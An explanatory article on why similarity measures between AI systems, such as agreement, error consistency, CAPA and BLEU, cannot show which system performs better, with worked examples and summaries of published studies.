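# Why similarity between AI systems does not measure performance

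## What similarity measures and performance measures tell us

A similarity measure shows how alike two AI systems' responses to the same inputs are, whether or not those responses are correct. A performance measure shows how well one system does a stated task, judged against a standard such as matching an answer key or producing a program that runs. Researchers and companies use both to compare language models, and it is easy to mistake a similarity figure for a performance figure.

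Suppose someone gives 100 multiple-choice questions to a new model and to a well-known model that serves as the reference, the system to which others are compared. The two models pick the same option on 90 questions, and the person concludes that the new model is nearly as good as the reference. This person has measured agreement, the share of items on which two systems give the same answer, and inferred accuracy from it without checking any answers against a key. On the ten questions where the models differ, the new model may be right every time and the reference wrong. Those differences would be corrections, and the new model would be the better of the two. The new model may also be wrong on all ten. Some of the 90 matching answers may be shared mistakes, where both models chose the same wrong option. Agreement of 90% means that the two accuracies are within ten points of each other, but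 it doesn't show which is higher, or whether both are high or both are low.

### Ways of measuring similarity

Agreement is popular partly because it can be computed without the correct answers, which accuracy requires. It needs only two sets of outputs, so it works on questions that nobody has marked. But such measures are high whenever the final answers match, "regardless of correctness or confidence", as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

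Correctness agreement uses the answer key. It is the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong. When only one system is right, the item counts as a disagreement, regardless of which system it was. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, so two systems that get every question wrong have perfect correctness agreement even if they never give the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out this flaw in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

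Accurate systems also match often by chance. Two unrelated systems that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each is right 50% of the time, they will match on 50% of items. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts this expected overlap from the observed overlap, then divides by the maximum possible difference: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Two models with 90% accuracy and an observed overlap of 91% therefore score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

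Other measures compare the probabilities models give to each possible answer. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that puts 49% and 51% on two options while another puts 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, though the models are almost identical. A model at 99% and 1% has the same top answer as a model at 51% and 49%, though the first is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing. KL divergence reflects these differences because it measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of p times the logarithm of p/q, where p is the first model's probability for an answer and q is the second's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is 0.0008 for the first pair of models and 0.62 for the second. Engineers use it to check a compressed model against its original.

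Free-text answers have no options to match, so similarity measures compare the texts themselves. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and compares the lists. These measures can give very different results for the same models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts and put 25 measures on a common scale. On this scale, 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself across repeated answers, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired responses. Embedding similarity was 0.905, ROUGE-L 0.505 and BLEU 0.341, because the models were saying similar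 things in different words. On 90 pairs of responses, human ratings of shared meaning correlated less with embedding similarity (0.417) than with a method that matched the texts sentence by sentence (0.606). How similar the models appear therefore depends on the measure, and none of the 25 measures assesses whether an answer is good.

All of these measures compare outputs. Others compare activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input. Klabunde and colleagues call the two kinds functional and representational similarity, and explain why neither can replace the other. If two networks' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone causes the difference, but networks with matching outputs may still have different activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues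 (2025) proved that models can be dissimilar internally even when their output probabilities are almost identical. They constructed pairs of models that arrange the vectors for their possible answers differently. As those vectors grow longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same answer for each input, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero, but the arrangements remain just as different. A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), found that a stricter distance between outputs, computed on the raw scores before they become probabilities, does guarantee similar representations when it is small.

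Performance depends on a system's outputs, and output similarity is the kind of similarity people usually mistake for performance. From here on, "similarity" therefore mainly means similarity of outputs.

### Why a similarity score cannot pick the better system

Similarity is symmetric, so if A is 90% like B, then B is also 90% like A. "Better than" is not symmetric, because A and B can't each be better than the other.

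Suppose a rule picks the better of two systems from their similarity alone. Given A and B, in that order, with a similarity of 0.9, it picks the system named first, which is A. Given B and A, the similarity is still 0.9, so it again picks the system named first, which is now B. The rule has ranked each system above the other. The same thing happens if it picks the system named second. The problem is that the measure is symmetric, not that it is noisy, so more questions or a better symmetric formula will not help.

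Some similarity measures, such as KL divergence, are not symmetric, but the asymmetry does not show which model performs better. KL divergence is 0.62 from the confident model above (99% and 1%) to the hesitant one (51% and 49%), and 1.57 in the other direction. The difference comes from how the two models spread their confidence. The confident model did better if the first option is correct, because it put more probability on that option, and the hesitant model did better if the second is correct. Both KL figures are the same in either case. More generally, changing the answer key can reverse the models' ranking without changing any measure computed from their outputs alone.

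Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, use a different kind of asymmetric measure. They reword a sentence so that the reference model's prediction stays the same, then check whether the other model's prediction also stays the same. The score can change if the models are swapped, because the rewordings depend on which model is the reference. But a model can score high while giving the same wrong prediction for every rewording, and two models can score high while disagreeing on every item.

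One version of disagreement does show which model is better, because it divides the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the two models. With 10% disagreement and error rates of 20% and 25%, dividing by each error rate gives 0.5 and 0.4, and the larger value belongs to the more accurate model. But the error rates come from an answer key, and anyone who has them can compare the models directly.

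A similarity score can tell us about performance if we know from another source how accurate the reference is. If the reference is right on every item, agreement with it is the same as accuracy. If it is right on most items, agreement is some evidence of accuracy, and the strength of that evidence depends on the mistakes the two systems make.

### Equal scores do not make systems alike

People also make the reverse mistake of treating two systems with the same score as interchangeable, even though two models at 50% accuracy can be right on entirely different halves of a test. Researchers often do something similar when they use the gap in accuracy to measure behavioural similarity and count a small gap as high similarity.

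Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was still 16% to 38%. Such disagreement can substantially change a study's results when one model is swapped for another. Yang and Wang had eight language models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a school literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the human graders' scores. In a simulated drug study with a true effect of 1.0, they compared two annotators that were 93.6% and 93.8% accurate. One made most of its mistakes on treated patients, and the other on untreated patients. The estimated effect was 0.37 with one annotator's labels and 1.43 with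 the other's.

So similarity and performance don't determine each other, except that two systems that are almost always right have little room to differ.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

It can still be reasonable to look at similarity as a proxy for performance. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters, often because the real thing is slow, expensive or impossible to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth sorts proxies by how they relate to the goal. Some cover only part of what matters, as step count covers part of health. Some simplify how the parts combine. Others, called correlated proxies, measure something different that people expect to go along with the goal. Closeness to a reference system is a correlated proxy, because people look at it in the expectation that it goes along with quality, not because they want resemblance itself.

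The trouble starts when people select or train for the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern in the data tends to break down once the authorities use it as a lever. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's generalisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens, and each has a counterpart for similarity:

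- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A company that tests 200 models and keeps the one with the highest agreement with a reference will probably get a model that shares an unusual number of the reference's mistakes.
- Extremal: the relationship seen in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among weak models, the ones closer to a strong reference are usually better, but a model can only surpass the reference by departing from it.
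- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A developer edits a model's answers to copy the reference's phrasing, and text overlap rises while the errors stay.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the measure. A vendor who knows that buyers look for resemblance to a famous model trains for resemblance and neglects the rest.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it affects every imperfect measure. In the simplest case, the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate that scores ten points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, five points above average on the goal, so selecting on the proxy still helps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation stays useful as long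 as extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation stops helping and then does harm.

The starting point matters too. In Neth's toy example, value is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty, produced on a limited budget. Someone who measures only happiness and maximizes it ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a small gain for a person who began with two units of each (a total of 4) but a loss for one who began with three of each (a total of 6). The same plausibly holds for training a model to resemble a reference. A poor model pulled towards a good one will tend to improve, while a model that already beats the reference risks losing its corrections of the reference's errors.

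### Better at what

Capability is what a system can do when someone draws its abilities out well. Measured performance is indirect evidence of capability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it was built to detect, and that training on its questions weakens that correlation. Capability also depends on the task. One model can be better than another at translation and worse at arithmetic, so "nearly as good" in the opening case is incomplete unless the task is named.

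The definition of the task has to include how people will use the answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave models each benchmark question in several equivalent wordings and recorded the share of them that each model got right. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while a second has an independent 50% chance of being right on each wording of every question. Both average 50%. If a user can try five wordings and needs only one correct answer, the first model succeeds on 50% of questions and the second on about 97%. If all five answers must be correct, the first still succeeds on 50% but the second on only about 3%.

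Real models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, the model that led on the one-success test trailed on the all-five test. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the averages of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other. LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

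## What agreement between two systems reveals about their accuracy

Correctness agreement (c) is the share of items that two systems both get right or both get wrong. It limits how far apart their accuracies can be, and these limits follow from simple counting.

### How agreement limits the gap in accuracy

Let a and b be the two systems' accuracies, and let c be the share of test items that both get right or both get wrong. Those items contribute equally to a and b, so any gap between the accuracies comes from the remaining 1 − c of the test, where exactly one system is right. The gap is 1 − c if the same system is right on all of those remaining items, and zero if each system is right on half of them. So |a − b| is at most 1 − c, or equivalently, c is at most 1 − |a − b|.

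There is also a lower limit on c. The sum a + b counts an item twice if both systems are right, once if only one is, and not at all if neither is. Subtracting 1 leaves the share that both got right minus the share that both got wrong. Since c is the sum of those two shares, it can't be smaller than the difference between them, so c lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) states both limits.

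Suppose three systems answer 100 questions. A is right on questions 1 to 80, B on 1 to 90, and C on 1 to 70. A and B are both right on the first 80 and both wrong on the last ten, so they match on 90. A and C are both right on the first 70 and both wrong on the last 20, so they also match on 90. B avoids ten of A's mistakes and C makes ten new ones, but either difference lowers the match with A by ten. Someone who knows only A's accuracy and these two figures therefore cannot tell whether B or C is more accurate, although B is ahead by 20 points.

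B and C are the extreme cases. Any system with c = 0.90 against A differs from it on ten questions. If it gets k of those right, its accuracy is 70 + 2k per cent, so it could have any of eleven accuracies from 70% to 90%. In general, a − b = (1 − c)(2w − 1), where w is the share of the differing items that the first system gets right. The first system is more accurate if w is above one half and less accurate if w is below it, and c carries no information about w. Finding out which system is better therefore only requires marking the items on which their answers differ.

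A high c also puts very little constraint on the two systems' average accuracy. With c = 0.90, the average can be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A low c narrows that range. With c = 0.10, the average must be between 45% and 55%, although the two accuracies may differ by as much as 90 points.

Plain agreement, which needs no answer key, limits the gap in accuracy in the same way. Two systems that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so agreement is never larger than c, and the gap is at most 1 minus the agreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how many shared mistakes the matching answers can contain when two models check the same false claims. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of the claims and the other 5%, the share that both accept is 0.5% if their errors are independent, and 5% if the worse model makes every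 error the better one makes. The number of false claims that neither model flags can therefore vary tenfold while both accuracies stay fixed.

### Why agreement rises with accuracy

Two systems that are each right on 95% of items agree on at least 90% of them (0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90). They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which is at most 10% of items.

Agreement also depends on accuracy when systems are far from perfect. If two systems have accuracies a and b and their errors are unrelated, their expected match is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which extends the earlier formula for equal accuracies. When the reference system has 90% accuracy, this becomes 0.1 + 0.8a. A system with unrelated errors would then match the reference on 58% of items if its accuracy were 60%, on 74% if it were 80%, and on 90% if it were perfect. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image-recognition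 models, raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

If a set of systems had unrelated errors, ranking them by closeness to a good reference would put them in the right order, given enough items. This is probably much of why ranking by similarity seems to work. It fails once errors are related. For example, a copy of a reference that is right on 90% of items matches it on every item, so the copy ranks above a perfect system, which matches on only 90%. Ranking by similarity also fails on tests that are hard for the reference. If the reference is right on 30% of items, a system with accuracy a and unrelated errors has an expected match of 0.7 − 0.4a, so systems match the reference less as they get better.

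### Error consistency

Because accuracy alone produces so much overlap, a test of whether two systems fail on the same items has to correct for it. Geirhos and colleagues proposed such a measure, error consistency, in 2020, adapting the kappa (κ) statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people use similar strategies, and reasoned that systems with the same strategy should make mistakes on the same pictures. Error consistency is the chance-corrected agreement described earlier, computed from c: κ = (c − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp is the expected match ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

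A κ of 0 means that the systems match as often as unrelated systems with the same accuracies would, and a negative κ means that they match less often. A κ of 1 means that they are right on exactly the same items.

Two systems with accuracies of 90% and 80% that match on 86% of items have a c_exp of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and a κ of 0.12 / 0.26, or about 0.46. Two systems that are each right half the time and match on 73% of items have a c_exp of 0.50 and a κ of 0.23 / 0.50, also 0.46. κ is about the same for both pairs, even though the systems in the first pair are much more accurate and one of them is clearly better than the other.

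κ would not change if every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right. The pair at 90% and 80% accuracy would drop to 10% and 20% but still match on 86% of items. The algebra in *More Accurate, Less Human* shows why, since κ equals twice the covariance between the two sets of right-or-wrong marks, divided by 1 − c_exp. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, which the marks of two systems can do at any level of accuracy. In data from Geirhos and colleagues, two networks called CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.71 on pictures in which an object had the texture of a different object, yet each identified the object's shape correctly only 18% of the time.

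People sometimes take κ to be similarity with accuracy removed, but Geirhos and colleagues themselves note that it isn't independent of accuracy. The limits on c carry over to κ, and they are tight when the accuracies differ:

| Accuracies | Possible c | c_exp | Possible κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | −1 to 1 |
| 80% and 70% | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.62 | −0.32 to 0.74 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.15 to 0.62 |
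| 95% and 95% | 0.90 to 1 | 0.905 | −0.05 to 1 |
| 100% and 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Systems B and C each match A on 90 questions. After the chance correction, κ is 0.62 for A and B but 0.74 for A and C, so C looks more similar to A than B does, even though C is the worst of the three. In the extreme case, a perfect system's κ with any imperfect system is exactly 0, however good the imperfect system is.

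Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that result in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* and give κ a more concrete meaning. Suppose a system copies a reference system's response with some probability and otherwise responds independently. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals the copying probability, so a κ of 0.46 corresponds to copying 46% of the time. This does not hold when their accuracies differ, unless the reference is right on exactly half of the items, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items on which it scores 50%.

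That makes κ easier to interpret, but it still doesn't show whether a system is more or less accurate than the reference. Suppose the reference is right on half the items, and two other systems each copy its right-or-wrong outcome 60% of the time. On the remaining items, one is right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their overall accuracies are 66% and 34%, yet both have a κ of 0.6 with the reference.

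Two systems can also have a positive κ without having anything in common. If every system gets the easy half of a test right, and two unrelated systems each get 60% of the hard half right, both score 80% overall. They match on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% of the test, compared with the 68% expected by chance from their overall scores. The resulting κ of 0.25 comes entirely from some questions being harder than others.

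The measure is also noisy, particularly for accurate systems, because it depends on few errors. On a 100-question test, two systems at 95% accuracy make five mistakes each. Each additional question that both get wrong raises κ by 0.21, compared with 0.04 for two systems at 50% accuracy. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When accuracy is near 100% and there are few items, the estimates are also too low on average, because in some samples one system makes no mistakes and κ drops to 0. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 items and accuracies around 75%, never above 90%.

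Published rankings have often rested on much less. Klein and colleagues resampled the data behind a ranking of 52 image models by error consistency with people, and every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. On average, the resampled rankings ordered about 94% of model pairs the same way as the original, so the broad order was stable, but the order of neighbouring models was not.

### CAPA

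Like correctness agreement, error consistency counts different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to correct this and to use the probabilities a model gives each option. CAPA has the same form as κ but defines the observed and expected match differently.

The observed term is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over the questions. The expected term uses p₁ and p₂, the average probabilities that the models put on the correct option:

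expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

The last factor assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, its chosen answer gets a probability of 1 and the other options get 0. For two-option questions scored this way, CAPA equals error consistency.

On questions with more than two options, error consistency and CAPA can differ widely. Suppose two models answer the same half of a set of four-option questions correctly and always choose different wrong answers on the other half. Their error consistency is 1. For CAPA, their observed agreement is 0.5 and their expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or about 0.33, which gives a score of only 0.25.

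Goel and colleagues also give a small example with probabilities, using two questions with two options each. The first model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the options of the first question, and 0.8 and 0.2 to those of the second. The second model assigns 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The first option is correct for the first question, and the second option is correct for the second. Both models favour the first option each time, so both get the first question right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is again 1. The observed term in CAPA is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, which is 0.61. Each model assigns an average of 0.55 to the correct option, so the expected term is 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21.

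Because CAPA is calculated from probabilities, it can be 0 even for two copies of the same model. If the model puts 80% on the correct option of every two-option question, the copies' observed and expected agreement are both 0.68. Answers drawn from those probabilities would match no more often than those of two unrelated models with the same accuracy, and CAPA measures only agreement beyond that level.

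Goel and colleagues built CAPA to study AI oversight, in which some models grade or train others and a mistake that both models make is likely to go unnoticed. CAPA does this job better than error consistency does, but it was not built to rank models. Like κ, it stays the same when the two models swap places. If A, B and C answered four-option questions and always chose the same wrong option when they failed together, CAPA would be 0.63 for A and B and 0.76 for A and C, so C, the worst system, would again look closest to A.

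### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models from a public leaderboard on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers, so that models built from one another would not inflate the average. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

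Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, since most of those questions have ten options. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

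Accuracy predicted part of the variation in how often pairs of models shared wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts that two models from different companies would share about 74% of their wrong answers if both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% if both were one standard deviation below.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. If 80% of all wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and 10% to each of the other two, unrelated models will give the same wrong answer 66% of the time, which is more than the HELM average. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate the chance rate for each pair from how often other models' wrong answers to the same questions coincide.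 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead keeps each model's overall habits in choosing wrong options but shuffles its choices across questions. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed, a rate of 0.67, compared with 0.31 after shuffling. The sample is very small, but models from two companies do seem to share more mistakes than their general habits would produce.

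Newer models show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with a known right answer. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. (For two models with equal accuracy, this correlation equals κ.) Five smaller models with public weights averaged 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20.

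Using models from different companies doesn't reduce shared errors much. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro among 15 models from nine providers. The correlation was almost the same across providers (0.380) as within them (0.402). On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average was 0.46, and the gap between cross-provider and within-provider correlations was somewhat larger.

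It is less clear why errors converge. There is only weak evidence so far that question difficulty explains it. Strong models have already solved the easy questions, so their remaining mistakes might fall on the same hard ones, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among the frontier models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. However, they judged difficulty by the small models' performance, and different questions may be hard for frontier models.

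*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mentions flawed questions, along with shared training data and shared misconceptions, as a possible reason that models give the same wrong answers. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of a test, two perfect models will both score 97%, with the same correct answers marked wrong. Their measured error similarity will be as high as it can be, although neither made a real mistake. As models improve, such questions account for a larger share of their remaining errors. Flawed questions may help explain a result of Chen, who found that all 67 models in a larger pool missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. But very hard problems would produce the same result, so this is a guess.

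### Why the trend does not rank two models

Strong models make similar mistakes, but a new model that makes the same mistakes as a strong one is not necessarily strong.

Similarity does give some information about accuracy when models differ widely in accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight models. Part of the reason is that a large difference in accuracy limits how far errors can overlap. For the two groups' average accuracies of 89% and 66%, a formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives a maximum correlation of about 0.49, which is still far above 0.07. A new model whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 with those of a frontier model could not be 66% accurate on this test, and in that sense similarity does rule out very weak models.

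The trend does not help people choose between models of roughly the same standard, which is the choice they usually face. It describes what happens on average when both models in a pair improve together, whereas comparing candidates with a fixed reference varies only one model in the pair. The highest possible κ rises to 1 as a candidate's accuracy approaches the reference's, then falls as the candidate improves further, reaching 0 at perfect accuracy. A candidate with a middling κ could therefore be less or more accurate than the reference.

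The same-wrong-answer rate that Kim and colleagues use leaves out every question that exactly one of the two models got right, and those questions alone determine which model is better. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time they both miss a question, and one could still score 20 points higher.

Factors other than accuracy also make models' mistakes similar. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the Hugging Face models, sharing a base architecture raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by 0.076, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by only 0.050. So a model may resemble a strong one because the two are related rather than because it is equally good. But on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues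 knew of no public connection between them. Accuracy, company and the other factors in their regressions explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so much of the variation depends on the particular pair.

Tieman and Markou looked for some of that remainder. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by how well a text compressor could shrink two answers together, a sign that the answers have a similar structure. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks whose questions were entirely different from the prompts. Pairs whose answers were less alike in structure gave the same wrong answer less often, even with the pair's average accuracy, the gap in accuracy between the two models and the similarity in meaning of their answers held constant. The correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, at −0.22. When they compared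 the answers by meaning alone, with accuracy held constant, the correlation was −0.02, which they could not distinguish from zero. So two models whose chat answers say much the same things may or may not make the same mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues' second dataset shows more directly that models can be similar without being accurate. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the GPT, Claude and Grok models averaged 71% accuracy, not far above the open-weight models' 65%. The first group's error correlation was 0.60, slightly higher than on the test where they were right 92% of the time.

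Comparing a model with a group of models instead of a single reference has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. By the limit on c, the best model's correctness must differ from the majority's on at least 6.2% of the questions. A system that repeated the majority's answers would always agree with the majority, so it would rank above the best model in any ranking by closeness to the consensus.

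## Scoring systems by closeness to a reference answer

Many benchmarks score a system by how closely its answers match reference answers, such as a professional's translation, a programmer's solution or a list of labels. The score measures agreement with whoever produced the reference, which can differ from accuracy when some of the reference answers are wrong. The size of the difference can be found by simple counting.

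### Shared mistakes and corrections

Suppose each question has one right answer. A system matches the reference when both are right and when they make a shared mistake. It is accurate when both are right and when it makes a correction. As shares of the whole test:

agreement = both right + shared mistakes

accuracy = both right + corrections

agreement − accuracy = shared mistakes − corrections

Scoring by closeness to a reference answer rewards a system for repeating the reference's mistakes and penalizes it for correcting them. The last line omits questions that only the reference gets right and questions on which the two give different wrong answers, because these count against the system whether it is scored on closeness or correctness.

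The two terms can cancel out. If a system repeats the reference's mistake on 5% of questions and corrects it on another 5%, its score equals its accuracy, even though the grading is wrong on 10% of questions.

A system's score can differ from its accuracy only because of questions that the reference gets wrong. If r is the reference's accuracy, the difference is at most 1 − r in either direction, so a lead of more than 2(1 − r) guarantees that the leading system is more accurate. The lead must exceed six points if the reference is right on 97% of questions, and 40 points if it is right on 80%. A system with a smaller lead may also be more accurate, depending on how the systems' errors relate to the reference's.

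### When a flawed reference gives the right order

A flawed reference can still order systems correctly if its errors are unrelated to theirs. Suppose each question has k options, the system's accuracy is a, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The expected agreement then has the same form as the expected term in CAPA:

expected agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) / (k − 1)

Each extra point of accuracy changes expected agreement by r − (1 − r)/(k − 1) points. This is positive whenever r is greater than 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. Even a mediocre reference can therefore rank the systems correctly, given enough questions.

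A poor reference makes it harder to tell systems apart. If questions have four options and the reference is right on only 40% of questions, a system with 60% accuracy is expected to agree with the reference 32% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy 36% of the time. The more accurate system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to four. Separating the two systems this way takes roughly 20 times as many questions as it would with a perfect answer key, for the same reliability.

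Correctness agreement needs a reference that is right more than half the time. Plain agreement has a lower threshold because two different wrong answers don't count as a match. This lower threshold rises when some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time, as the average pair did on HELM, the reference has to be right on more than 37.5% of four-option questions instead of 25%.

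### When a copy outranks a perfect system

Scoring by closeness to a reference can rank systems in the wrong order when some share more of the reference's mistakes than others do. For example, a reference that is right on 80% of four-option questions might be used to score three systems. The first is always right, and the second is right on 90% of questions, with errors unrelated to the reference's. The third is a degraded copy that repeats the reference's answer, right or wrong, on 95% of questions and gives a different, wrong answer on the rest.

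| System | Shared mistakes | Corrections | Agreement with reference | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Independent | 0.7% | 18% | 73% | 90% |
| Degraded copy | 19% | 0% | 95% | 76% |

The copy ranks first by a wide margin, although it is the least accurate of the three and less accurate than the reference. The other two are ranked in the right order, as the formula predicts for systems whose errors are unrelated to the reference's.

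A score above the reference's accuracy is a warning sign. The copy can match right answers from the reference on at most 80% of this test, so at least 15 points of its score must come from shared mistakes. Anyone who knew the reference's accuracy could also use the copy's score and the limit from the previous section to conclude that the copy is at most 85% accurate.

### Machine translation

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, is the best-known score of this kind. Its premise is that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the share of the system's sequences that also appear in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference, so that a system can't score well by producing only a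 few safe words. In early tests, BLEU scores correlated highly with human ratings.

Translation differs from multiple choice because a sentence has many right translations. A system can be right in different words from a reference that is also right, and such valid alternatives lower agreement just as corrections do:

agreement − accuracy = shared mistakes − corrections − valid alternatives

BLEU reduces this penalty by giving partial credit for overlapping words, but a wrong translation can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The bank did not approve the loan". One system writes "The bank did approve the loan", and another writes "The bank refused to grant the loan". A version of BLEU that uses only single words and two-word sequences gives 0.76 to the first, which reverses the meaning, and 0.44 to the second, which is correct.

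Closeness to a reference translation measured quality reasonably well while machine translation was much worse than human translation. Most differences from the reference were then errors, so fewer differences usually meant a better translation. As systems approach the quality of the reference, more of the differences are corrections or valid alternatives.

The yearly comparison of systems at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, provides evidence of how good the references are, because raters score the human reference as if it were another system. In 2025 they mostly marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human reference was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat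 the human translation in ten pairs.

The gap varied greatly between languages. For English to Icelandic, the reference scored 87.5 and the best system 77.6. For English to Chinese, the reference scored 82.1 and ten systems scored higher, the best of them 88.4. A system that reproduced the Chinese reference word for word would have got a perfect BLEU score, but raters would presumably have scored it about six points below the best system.

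Human ratings have their own weaknesses. Kocmi and colleagues caution that raters' tastes in style or vocabulary may have influenced the results, and that WMT's translators don't necessarily work to the standard of a sworn or published translation. A further analysis of 40 documents translated from English into Serbian suggested that the official ratings of the human translation may have been too low, but that translation still came out clearly worse than Gemini's.

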